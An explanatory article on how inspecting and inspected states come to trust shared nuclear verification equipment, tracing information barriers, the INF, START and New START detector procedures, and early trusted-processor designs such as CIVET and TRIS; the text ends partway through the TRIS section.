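# The authentication and certification dilemma in shared verification equipment

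## Why one device must satisfy two parties that distrust each other

The authentication and certification dilemma arises in arms control verification when one state uses an instrument to check objects that another state keeps secret. The inspecting state has to trust the instrument to report accurately, and the inspected state has to trust it to reveal nothing beyond the agreed result. Many measures that reassure one state worry the other. Nuclear warheads are the classic case, and proposals since 2023 for verifying agreements on AI chips have faced the same difficulty.

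US–Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and attributing an agreed number of warheads to each. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a treaty limiting every warhead in an arsenal, including those in storage, could not rely on this method. Inspectors would have to examine individual warheads, whose designs are highly classified.

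The host is the party whose objects or facility are under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks the host's declaration. Many nuclear papers call the inspector the "monitoring party" or "monitor", and papers on AI call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

### Measuring a container without seeing the numbers

When a host dismantles a warhead and places its plutonium component in a sealed container, the inspector must check the host's declaration of the contents without opening the container. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, treat this as the general form of treaty monitoring and attribute the whole difficulty to the condition that the inspector must not observe anything sensitive. This condition doesn't apply to nuclear waste or spent reactor fuel, so both parties can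 read the gamma-ray and neutron counts off the same screen. A weapon component emits the same kinds of radiation, and much the same detectors would work on it, but the readings would also reveal something about the weapon to the inspector.

Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, sketch an instrument for such a case. A germanium detector beside the container records the energies of the gamma rays it emits. Each isotope emits at its own energies, so software can work out whether plutonium is present, how much plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239 (weapon plutonium has little plutonium-240), and whether it is metal or oxide. Neutron counters, read together with the gamma-ray result, give the mass. Russia classifies the isotopic composition of its plutonium, so a US inspector may not see these numbers or touch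 the machine, and sees only a red or green light.

The information barrier sits between the detectors and that light. It consists of the hardware, software and procedures that keep sensitive measurement data inside the device and let out only an agreed result. In Kouzes and Fuller's sketch, the barrier includes a watchdog that shuts the system down and purges all data if, for example, somebody opens the system while a classified item is in place.

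The light usually stands for one or more attributes, which are yes-or-no properties that the software derives from a measurement, typically by comparing a number with a threshold. Yan and Glaser describe a system with three attributes: plutonium is present, its mass exceeds 2 kilograms, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. How much a green light reveals depends on the thresholds. The United States has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium could hypothetically suffice for one nuclear device, so telling an inspector that a component contains more than 2 kilograms reveals very little. Yan and Glaser found no consensus among states on exact thresholds, even for the basic attributes.

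The alternative is a template, a stored measurement of a trusted reference item. The software compares the new reading with the stored one and reports only whether they match, without interpreting the physics. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, and unlike attributes, a template can identify a particular type of warhead. But someone first has to establish that the reference item was a real warhead, perhaps by letting the inspector pick one at random from deployed missiles. The template is also secret, so the parties have to protect it between inspections. An attribute system stores no such secret, and the parties can test it with an unclassified source.

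Either way, the light's result applies to the container at one moment. It cannot show that the contents came out of a warhead last week, or that the same container will go to the destruction plant tomorrow. For that the parties need a chain of custody, the record and physical control showing that nobody has swapped or altered an item between two moments. Tags and seals provide much of this assurance. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* (a resource page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit) explains that a seal must leave a permanent and unambiguous record of any entry but need not prevent it. The measuring device needs a chain of custody as much as the warhead does, since it may spend the months between inspections in the host's building.

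### What "authentication" refers to

In 2001 a joint task force of the US Departments of Energy and Defense worked out definitions that most later nuclear work follows. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), written for one of its working groups, sets them out. Through authentication, the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that what the equipment reports reflects the true state of the inspected item. Through certification, the host assures itself that the equipment will not divulge classified information and that it meets every other requirement for running in the host's facility. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, notes that certification therefore involves the people responsible for facility safety and physical security as well as those who guard information. He also writes that both parties want the device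 to show the agreed functionality and no additional functionality. An extra function could leak the host's secrets or deceive the inspector.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, uses "authentication" for data. In its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), authentication measures assure the agency that information is genuine and came from a particular piece of equipment, as a cryptographic signature does. The agency uses the terms vulnerability assessment, validation and authorization for trust in the equipment itself. Arms control work also needs signatures, because the host will often want to review data before the inspector receives them. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a unit that signs the data before the host reviews them and passes them on, so that the inspector can tell whether they are authentic. *Authentication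 in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) accordingly treats assurance of the equipment and assurance of the data as two related sets of measures under one name.

Physicists speak of authenticating the warhead, which means establishing that the object is what the host declares. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) use the word this way in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, which assesses how well gamma-ray and neutron methods can characterise an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know.

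One kind of authentication can succeed while another fails. A device running a rigged program can sign every reading correctly, so the data are authentic but the equipment is not, and its result for the warhead is worthless. A sound device with correctly signed data can still pass plutonium that was never in a weapon if the attributes it checks are too loose. It is safest to use "authentication" alone for equipment and to write "data authentication" and "warhead authentication" for the other senses.

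### Why each half is easy alone

MacArthur and colleagues call addressing either the host's or the inspector's concerns "relatively straightforward" by itself. A lead box with a green lamp on top would satisfy the host's concerns because it would leak no information. To satisfy only their own concerns, the inspector could bring a spectrometer from home, read the full spectrum and keep a copy.

An inspector who can see a spectrum can notice fraud in many ways, such as a missing peak, a count rate that does not fit the declared mass, or a curve that repeats the last one down to its random noise. The information barrier hides these signs, and MacArthur and colleagues note that it also hides any information that could confirm the declaration. The inspector therefore has to trust the machine instead of the data, and Kouzes and Fuller trace the need for authentication to this loss of detail.

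Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes a hidden switch, or trapdoor, that lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly during testing and give the inspector altered results in actual use. Ordinary testing does not find the switch because it is off while the test runs. The trigger might be a radio pulse, a date, or an odd sequence of button presses, so designers want the information barrier to stop signals going in as well as coming out. Such devices often have an open mode, which shows detailed data from unclassified test sources, and a secure mode, which shows only pass or fail. Kouzes and colleagues require that the measurement system be unable to detect which mode it is in, since a program that could detect the mode could give correct results in one and false results in the other.

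The host, in turn, fears that secret information will get out through a side channel, an unintended path that can exist without any malice. Tolk gives the example of counting time. A short count suggests a strong source, so an inspector with a wristwatch may learn something from how long the light takes to come on. Information may also leak through radio emissions, high-frequency signals on cables, and sound, and the host has to test for them all.

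The parties mostly agree on the design of the device. MacArthur and colleagues started from one list of principles: a modular and simple layout, complete documentation, minimal functionality, and parts that both sides can inspect. They judged only two principles irrelevant to the inspector and two irrelevant to the host. The host cares more that a fault does not release data and that the device holds no secrets when switched off. The inspector, who cannot guard the device in a foreign weapons plant, cares more about seals and access. Neither party will accept a "black box", meaning any element from the other side that it does not fully understand.

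### Who holds the device last

Even after the two parties agree on a design, each will insist on being the last to privately inspect the particular unit that will stand next to the container, but only one of them can be last.

If the inspector's experts take the device apart in their own laboratory, find it sound and hand it over, the host then checks it alone for transmitters and hidden memory. During that check, the host's technicians can replace a memory chip with one that carries the original program plus one extra rule. The inspector's examination then no longer applies to the device. It still shows green for a test source and red for an empty container, but it shows green for the declared container whatever is inside. A seal on the cabinet would not prevent this, because the host has to open the cabinet to make its own check.

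If the inspector's technicians spend an afternoon alone with the device after the host has certified it, they could add a little memory that stores the spectrum for later collection, or change the program so that the delay before the light comes on encodes the isotopic ratio. The device would still appear to the host to behave as agreed, but the host would lose a secret it could never recover.

A final check that both parties make side by side is a useful compromise, but it is short, and the experts cannot use their full set of tools. The most natural test, in which the inspector places a source unknown to the host in the device, is also hard to arrange. MacArthur and colleagues explain that the sources are kilograms of weapon-usable material inside the host's own facility, and that it is difficult to conceive of a way to insert one without the host knowing which one it is. An electronic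 pulse generator could imitate the detectors' signals, but this would leave the detectors themselves untested. Tolk notes that no one can remove a system for examination once it has measured a sensitive item, so the inspector cannot settle doubts afterwards by taking the used device home.

In practice, the host's requirements take priority. Kouzes and Fuller say that the inspector never has last private access before a classified measurement. The definitions also favor the host, who demands total confidence in certification, while the inspector accepts "appropriate" confidence in authentication. Kouzes and colleagues add that confidence in a system can approach 100 percent but not reach it, however much the inspector spends. A plausible reason for favoring the host is that a leak is permanent, whereas an inspector who doubts a green light can still raise the matter and ask for another visit.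 The inspector has to make up for the lost access in other ways. MacArthur and colleagues propose choosing at random among several copies that the host has already certified and sending another copy home with the inspector for examination.

### Who supplies the device

When the inspector supplies the equipment, they design, build and authenticate it, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. Most IAEA inspections work this way. When the host supplies the equipment, the order reverses, and the inspector's chance to authenticate it is, in MacArthur and colleagues' words, "often very constrained". Kouzes and Fuller expected that the host would most likely supply the equipment wherever the inspected items are sensitive.

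Buying a neutral product does not avoid the choice between host-provided and monitor-provided equipment. Brotz argues that these terms should refer to the last party that had sole control of the equipment. If the host buys a commercial detector and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-provided. Tolk recommends anonymous purchases, so that an adversary cannot tamper with an order meant for a known customer. This protects a component on its way from the factory, but someone still has to store it after delivery.

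In joint development, the two parties design the equipment together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy, called the "gold copy". Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking a component. A functional comparison checks whether a circuit or program does what the requirements list and nothing else, and it is likely to leave some doubt. An exact comparison checks whether the item matches a trusted copy, for example by looking for any bit of the software that differs, and its uncertainty can be very small. Parties that have settled the functional questions together need only exact comparisons later. However, joint development does not determine who keeps the finished unit the night before the inspection, so the parties still compete for last access to it.

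MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons to think that the conflict is milder than it looks. Most such agreements are reciprocal, so the host will later be the inspector, which discourages it from taking unnecessary advantage of its position. Either party can also veto the design, so a device that satisfies only the host will never enter service.

Both points carry weight during negotiations, but less afterwards. Reciprocity restrains behaviour that the other side can see, such as refusing access or dragging out a certification. It does little to deter a hidden switch, because a state cannot retaliate for a trick it has not found. It also depends on both states having something to inspect, and Brotz observes that in a multilateral treaty a party may be an inspector without ever being a host. The veto applies to the design but not to individual units, and it is worth more to the state that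 could more easily live without the treaty. MacArthur and colleagues explicitly assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, and set aside the case in which one is not. That excludes a host that has secretly decided to keep some of the warheads it promised to destroy, which is the host against which the inspector most needs authentication.

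## Inspector-supplied equipment under the INF and START treaties (1987–2026)

Under the first treaties that allowed radiation measurements of an adversary's missiles, the inspectors supplied the detectors. American teams designed, built and maintained the instruments they carried onto Soviet bases, so they had little difficulty trusting the equipment. The Soviet and later Russian hosts had to make sure the foreign equipment did only what the treaty allowed. Most detector rules in the INF, START and New START treaties therefore concern certification, although some protect the inspector's equipment while it is in the host's country.

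### Telling one warhead from three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. During the negotiations the Soviet Union announced that it would convert some bases for the banned SS-20 into bases for the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, which reproduces part of an official history of the inspections, the Americans worried that a sealed SS-25 canister on its launch vehicle might contain an SS-20, which could fit inside. US negotiators argued that the number of warheads distinguished the two systems in the field, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one.

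Plutonium emits neutrons constantly, mostly because plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, and fast neutrons pass through a canister wall. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure these neutrons from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989, a special American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and recorded the neutrons coming from warheads in their canisters. The Soviet officials escorting the team confirmed the figures on the spot, and these became the benchmark for all later measurements.

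A memorandum of agreement of 21 December 1989 set the procedure. Inspectors placed their detectors outside each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded, processed and plotted the counts. If the results differed from the benchmark by no more than 50 percent, the missile counted as outside the treaty. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.

Even with a 50 percent tolerance, the measurement could distinguish a three-warhead SS-20 from an SS-25 if the warheads of both missiles emitted neutrons at similar rates. The SS-20 canister would read about three times the SS-25 benchmark, and the host would have to block half the neutrons to bring the reading within tolerance. Removing warheads would have been easier. An SS-20 with a single warhead might have passed, because the detector measured only neutrons and gave no information about the missile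 underneath.

Whatever the readings, inspectors could also choose one canister at random at the end of the measurements and have the host open it. If one canister in nine concealed an SS-20, opening one would find it only one time in nine, but Soviet commanders could not know in advance which canister the team would pick or when the next team would come. In each of the treaty's first three years, each side made all 20 short-notice inspections it was allowed, though not all of them were at converted bases.

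The 1989 benchmark was a template that both sides could see, unlike the templates used in later warhead projects. It did not have to be hidden inside a machine, because the Soviet Union had already accepted that American inspectors would know how many neutrons came through the canister.

### CargoScan at Votkinsk

The treaty also allowed each side to station inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile plant. Soviet inspectors lived near a former missile plant at Magna, Utah, and about 30 Americans lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had assembled the SS-20 and was assembling the SS-25. *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, a March 1990 Los Angeles Times report, described the SS-25 as essentially a variation of the SS-20, so inspectors would not be able to tell which missile was leaving by looking at a closed canister on a railcar.

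The American solution was CargoScan, in which a cable pulled the railcar through a building where an X-ray source imaged the missile inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors told the two missiles apart by using the image to measure the length and diameter of the second stage. They scanned only missiles whose declared length, confirmed by hand measurement, exceeded a treaty limit.

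Soviet engineers laid the foundation and built a rail spur and a shielding wall for the installation, and the Americans supplied the equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents and then, after American testing, the equipment and operating procedures before anyone could scan a railcar. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready.

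In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety procedures. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the December memorandum, and the Soviet officials disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists gives the sequence that followed:

- On 1 March a railcar left the plant with a missile. Peterson's inspectors measured it by hand and he asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused, since it had not yet agreed that CargoScan was operational. By mutual agreement the railcar went into a climate-controlled building inside the American compound, where US inspectors watched it for more than a week.
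- On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that more railcars would leave without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken, and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did.
- Later that day two more railcars left after a manual inspection only.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Officials believed this was the highest-level complaint yet made under the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times, which placed the departures on a Saturday, a day later than the official history. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look for the United States and Lev Kokurin for the Soviet Union. In five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan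 able to do everything the memorandum provided for. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

The dispute was mostly about certification. X-ray safety counts as a certification issue under the broad definition, which includes the safety of the host's facility. The objection to magnetic tape probably concerned information, since inspectors could keep a recorded image and analysts could study it far more closely than a dimension check required. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviets wanted to be sure the machine did not photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, which supports this interpretation. The decision to open the canister on 9 March is also consistent with it, because an open canister shows the outside of a missile, while an X-ray can show what lies beneath the casing.

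The two sides also disagreed about when certification had ended. Peterson treated the treaty and the memorandum as permission to operate. Soviet officials treated the memorandum as approval of a design, and reserved judgment on the installed machine and its procedures. The order of approvals set in 1989 gives the Soviet position some support, but it does not justify sending railcars past the machine while the question was open. Some officials may have welcomed the delay for other reasons. However, the experts found a remedy in under a week without reducing what the machine could do, which suggests that the technical objections were real and fairly narrow. Neither side doubted that CargoScan measured missiles correctly, so authentication was not in dispute.

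### The START procedure, step by step

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them. Inspectors used neutron detectors to check that certain objects were not nuclear, such as cruise missiles that the host declared to carry conventional warheads. They also checked objects that the host said were not warheads on the front section of a ballistic missile, which holds the re-entry vehicles with their warheads.

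The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's implementing body, adopted the *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* in Geneva on 28 September 1995, and these rules became Annex 15 to the inspection protocol. The American set consisted mainly of two neutron detectors designed at Sandia National Laboratory, two electronic counters and a small calibration source emitting about 3,000 neutrons a second. It also included ten plastic bags for bad weather and three pocket calculators. The Russian set was much the same, but its older detector took 1,000 seconds to make a count that the American one made in 150.

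Before its first inspection with detectors, the inspecting state handed over one specimen of each item of equipment, apart from the calibration source, "for purchase or examination by the inspected Party". The host then had 30 days to say whether it would permit the equipment. Until it agreed, the inspecting state could bring no other detectors into the country. If the host bought the specimen, its engineers could take it apart completely, which they could not do with the units meant for inspections.

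The inspector next delivered between one and three working sets to each point of entry, the airport where inspection teams arrived. The host had five days to examine them. Its technicians could partially disassemble a set, but only with non-damaging methods and with the other side present. The inspector could then test the set to check that the examination had not damaged it. The sets stayed in a secure room at the point of entry, inside tamper-proof containers that the inspector provided.

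An inspection team that arrived later examined the containers with an escort present and chose one of the stored sets. It could also bring a spare set, mainly as a reserve, but had to use a stored set if at least one was untouched and working. If somebody had tampered with all the containers, the team could use its spare. If the containers were intact but no set worked, the team could use its spare after the escort had examined it, which could delay the inspection by no more than 12 hours. The inspector took the failed sets home and had to explain the fault to the host.

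The team had up to four hours to test the chosen set. It took two background readings with the calibration source at least three metres away, then placed the source against the detector and took two more. Each pair had to agree within 30 percent of its average. The inspectors then calculated the detector's sensitivity as

S = (C − B) / (T × F),

where C is the average count with the source, B the average background count, T the counting time and F the equivalent flux marked on the source. The result had to agree within 15 percent with the laboratory value written on the detector. This test covered the whole instrument from the detector to the display. It also needed no weapon material, only a small source that the inspector had calibrated at home.

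At the site the inspectors repeated the test, and if no detector worked, the inspection went ahead without one. The inspectors chose the measurement point on the object and the detector's distance from it, between seven centimetres and two metres. The escort chose the room, positioned the detector and took the readings while the inspectors watched. The escort could also use shields to keep neutrons from the real warheads on the same missile out of the detector, as long as the shields did not block neutrons from the object being measured.

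This procedure largely avoids the contest over last private access to the equipment. After a working set reached the host's country, neither side was supposed to be alone with it. The host took it apart while the inspector watched, the inspector's containers protected it in storage, and the escort handled it during the measurement in front of the team. This made the host's check weaker, since it could fully dismantle the purchased specimen but had to infer from a partial examination that the working units were the same. The inspector's weak point was storage in a foreign building, where a host able to defeat the containers without leaving a trace could have altered a detector in a way its test would miss.

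### The comparison number

The escort first measured background radiation at least ten metres from the object, twice, and took the average. If the average exceeded 450 counts, the escort had to find a quieter place. The two sides then worked out a comparison number N from the average background B:

N = B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number.

For a background of 100 counts, the comparison number was 140, which is the background plus four times its square root. The escort then took two readings of the object. If their average was 140 or less, the treaty treated the object as non-nuclear. If it was higher, the inspectors recorded this in their report. For a cruise missile, a reading above the comparison number at any of up to four points led to further inspection.

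The factor of four allows for random fluctuations in radioactive decay. A detector that registers B counts on average varies by about √B from one measurement to the next. Averaging two readings reduces this variation, but the rule compares two such averages, one for the background and one for the object, and their difference again varies by about √B. A non-nuclear object would therefore fail only if its average exceeded the background average by four standard deviations. This happens by chance about once in 30,000 comparisons, so an honest host faces little risk of a false alarm.

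It also left the inspector enough sensitivity. Under the later New START treaty, Russian detectors had to register at least 20 counts a second in a flux of one neutron per square centimetre per second. At a distance of one metre, a source of 3,000 neutrons a second, about as strong as the calibration source, would add roughly 70 counts in 150 seconds, bringing the total to about 170, well above the limit of 140. A few kilograms of weapon plutonium emit on the order of 100,000 neutrons a second, and a host would have to block about 98 percent of them to stay under the limit at that distance. The method would work poorly for a device made only of highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

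Shielding was the obvious way to cheat, and Annex 15 contained a check for it on cruise missile containers. The escort put the calibration source inside the container, and the detector counted neutrons through the wall at points the inspectors had chosen. The escort then repeated the measurement at the same distance with no wall in between. If the wall let through less than half the neutrons, the inspectors recorded the result. A container that hid a plutonium warhead by absorbing nearly all its neutrons would have failed by a wide margin.

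### New START and the host's discretion

START expired in December 2009, and New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. New START's detector rules, in Part Five of the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, keep the comparison number and much of START's procedure but give the host more control over the equipment.

Under Part Five, the host could impound any item of inspection equipment if, in its own opinion, the item could perform functions unconnected with the inspection. The two governments could later dispute the decision in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, while the item stayed in storage or went home with the team. The annex also limited the software on Russian detectors to two modes. One showed how far the neutron count exceeded background, and the other counted all neutrons over a period set by the operator. A short list of permitted functions makes certification easier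 because the host's experts can treat anything else they find as a violation. The experts had more to examine than in 1995 because the Russian set now included data cables and service software on a CD.

The host could also supply the detectors if the commission agreed. It then gave the inspector a specimen and its design documentation, and the inspector had 30 days to accept or refuse the equipment. Inspectors could partially disassemble the working sets and put their own seals on the cases. The routine test of a host-supplied set was much weaker, however. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, inspectors could check it with a host-provided neutron source no more than once every two years. At other times, a set passed if two background readings were within 30 percent of their average. A detector rigged to show a steady low number regardless of what was in front of it would pass this background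 test, so the inspector had to rely on the seals, the earlier disassembly and the choice among stored sets.

If the commission did not agree, the inspector supplied the detectors under rules close to those of 1995. The host had eight hours instead of five days to examine a working set. The escort measured background at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber instead of ten metres from the object. If the object stayed on the missile or bomber during the measurement, the inspectors used a multiplier agreed in the commission instead of the factor of four, presumably because the real warheads nearby raised the count.

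*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, from Sandia Lab News, shows that American inspectors continued to bring their own equipment. Sandia designed the original detector for INF in the late 1980s, and the parties later approved it for START and New START. Spare parts eventually became so scarce that engineers were calling retired suppliers, so Sandia built a lighter replacement, making fewer than 24 sets. Russia examined the new equipment for 30 days before approving it. A simple instrument that changes only once in several decades rarely has to be certified again.

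The greatest change from START to New START was in who decided whether to take measurements. Under START, the parties were to use the detectors in the inspections covered by Annex 15, following its procedures. Under Part Six of the New START annex, inspectors could designate any object on a missile's front section that the escort had declared non-nuclear, and the escort had to demonstrate to their satisfaction that it was. Detectors "may be used, at the discretion of the inspected Party". An inspector with doubts could reject the demonstration and record the disagreement, but could not insist on a neutron count. The host could therefore use a detector to clear itself, or offer another kind of demonstration if it had something to hide.

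### After the inspections stopped

In the first year of New START, each side carried out the maximum of 18 inspections, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and none has taken place since. The United States asked to resume them in 2022, and Russia refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending key provisions, including inspections and data exchanges. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the United States responded by withholding its own treaty data and denying Russia inspections of US bases.

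Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. The State Department found no large-scale breach. However, it reported that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit without inspections, and that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes that assessment to national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites and other intelligence sources.

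New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded when the treaty ended. That day, President Trump called for a new "modernized" treaty instead of an extension. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records a Russian statement of 11 February that Russia would observe the central limits as long as the United States did. This unilateral promise includes no right of inspection. In October, the Kommersant article *Садитесь, тройка!* found no treaty, tacit arrangement or negotiation that had replaced New START.

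Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable and announced no arms control talks. The detector rules in the annex are therefore not binding on any country. A new agreement could readopt them, since the United States and Russia both know the equipment, but the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future.

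### Why a neutron count needed no information barrier

None of these treaties required the detector to hide its readings from the inspector. Under START and New START, this was mainly because the escort placed the detector in front of objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. If the declaration was true, the detector would show only background, which revealed nothing secret. A reading far above background would have exposed a false declaration, which was the purpose of the measurement. Because the equipment never recorded a secret, the inspectors could also take it home and examine it as thoroughly as they liked in their own laboratory.

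The INF detectors measured real warheads, but the neutron counts revealed little. The Sandia detector surrounds tubes of helium-3 gas with polyethylene, which slows neutrons so that the gas can capture them. Slowing the neutrons removes most of the information about their original energy, so the counter registers only how many arrive. The count depends on the amount of plutonium, its isotopic composition, the number of warheads, their distance from the detector and everything in between. An inspector cannot separate these factors from a single count, though a state that already knew some of them could learn something about the rest. The Soviet Union accepted that risk when it agreed to the benchmark measurements.

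A neutron count is enough when the host would have to suppress neutrons to cheat, as it would to pass off three warheads as one or a nuclear cruise missile as a conventional one. It does little to prove that a sealed container holds a warhead component, because any neutron source of the right strength would produce the same count. Some neutron sources, such as the calibration source in the inspectors' kit, contain no plutonium. To rule out a substitute, inspectors need the gamma-ray energies and other details that the host classifies, so the instrument needs an information barrier.

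## Host-supplied equipment and the first information barriers (1989–2001)

Gamma rays reveal details about a warhead that a neutron count does not. In July 1989, American physicists recorded the gamma rays from a Soviet warhead aboard the cruiser Slava, off Yalta. The Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships, but the US government replied that nobody could verify such limits. The US Navy, which neither confirms nor denies that a ship carries nuclear weapons, opposed any Soviet inspection of its vessels. To show that inspectors could detect a warhead at sea, the Soviet government let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, bring detectors aboard the Slava. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) states that neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders so close to one of its warheads with a high-resolution gamma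 detector.

### What the Black Sea spectrum revealed

The team placed a germanium detector on the missile's launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the centre of the missile. Steve Fetter, who analysed the data, recalled in CNDSI's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026), part of a Columbia University oral history, that Gorbachev overrode people from the Soviet weapon laboratories who disapproved of the measurement, and that the time limit was five minutes. The physicists collected 24 minutes of data. A time limit is a crude information barrier because a shorter count leaves more uncertainty in every peak.

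The spectrum had peaks at the energies of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which was strong evidence of a warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, also drew some less obvious conclusions:

- A peak at 2,614 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the usual unit of gamma-ray energy) came from the decay of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature. The Soviet Union must have fed uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel into its enrichment plants.
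- Only about 4 to 6 percent of the uranium was uranium-238, so the warhead's uranium was highly enriched.
- Gamma rays of 186 keV travel about a third of a millimetre through uranium before they interact. Because the detector registered them, almost no heavy metal could lie outside the uranium-235.
- Plutonium-240 made up about 4 percent of the plutonium, a figure of the kind that Russia classifies.

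The team then tried to reconstruct the warhead by adjusting the layers of a simple model until its predicted peaks matched the measured ones. Models with a uranium shell directly around a plutonium shell did not match the measurements. Many models with explosive or another light material around the plutonium did, with 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and 3 to 10 centimetres of explosive. A change in one layer could offset a change in another, so Fetter and colleagues concluded that such spectra cannot reveal sensitive design details, at least when measured from a few positions with less than an hour of counting.

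That conclusion gives only limited support to open measurement. One short measurement through a steel launch tube had ruled out one arrangement of the materials and revealed something about Soviet uranium production. Inspectors monitoring dismantlement would take many measurements, often of components with much less material in the way, and a weapons laboratory could probably build better models than the physicists' simple shells. A host also has to decide what to release before it knows what the other side's analysts can learn from it.

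Fetter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They suggested equipment that would collect data only in narrow energy bands, for example around 186, 414, 769 and 2,614 keV. American laboratories mostly chose instead to have a computer collect the spectrum without showing it to the inspector.

### CIVET: one board and four memory cards

Brookhaven National Laboratory developed one of the first such computers in the early 1990s and called it CIVET, for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology. It consisted of a germanium detector, some commercial electronics and one custom-built circuit board. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, explain that the board had no operating system and that its only memory was on four removable cards:

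- The program card held the software that both parties had agreed on.
- The security card, which the inspector supplied, held a check code for each word of that program.
- The template card held the reference measurement, and the host controlled it.
- The working card held the new spectrum and lost it when the power went off.

At start-up the board checked each program word against the inspector's security card and halted if they disagreed. The security card also held the data needed to unscramble the template card, so the template was useless without it. The board could not write to the security card, which made it hard for the inspector to take a spectrum home on it.

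The visitor saw only "go" or "no-go" on a small display. Before that, they could compile the agreed source code themselves and compare the result with the host's version byte by byte. They could also inspect the manufacturer's full specification of the processor, including the pattern of metal on the chip. For other chips, Vanier and colleagues proposed buying many of the same kind and destructively testing a random sample. The check code offered modest protection. It had at most 8 bits for each 16-bit word, so on average at least 256 words would share a code, and a skilled forger might find a substitute.

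In 2001 a Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics was studying the design from two sides, as a guard protecting secrets and as a violator trying to steal them or falsify the result. The team warned that a component that looks like a capacitor or resistor might be a memory chip, and recommended measuring the voltage in each circuit with the power off to find hidden batteries. It also described an attack in which a violator puts a radioactive label in or on the inspected object, and a program gives a false result when it detects the label. A shielded case does not block this trigger, because the label's gamma rays enter through the detector.

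### TRIS: a template that neither side can alter

Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It grew out of a system that the US weapons plant at Pantex had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers. Sandia had adapted that method for arms control in 1997, but the adapted version used a laptop, which is difficult to inspect, and had little protection beyond an unclassified display.

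*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a sodium iodide detector connected to a commercial analyser, which sorts the detector's pulses by energy. Sandia replaced the analyser's backup battery with a resistor so the analyser would lose its data when switched off. The analyser passes the spectrum to a "trusted processor", a welded steel can containing two identical computers. The "red" computer handles classified data, and the "black" one runs the keypad and a four-line display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes. Once a measurement begins, only whole-number codes can cross, and the black computer shows a fixed message for each one.

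To compare an item with its template, the red computer subtracts the background and divides the spectrum into 17 energy groups. It then calculates, in essence,

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the new reading in group i, tᵢ the template's reading, σᵢ the expected uncertainty in their difference, and n the number of groups compared. The item matches if the result is below 4, which means that the readings typically differ by less than two standard deviations.

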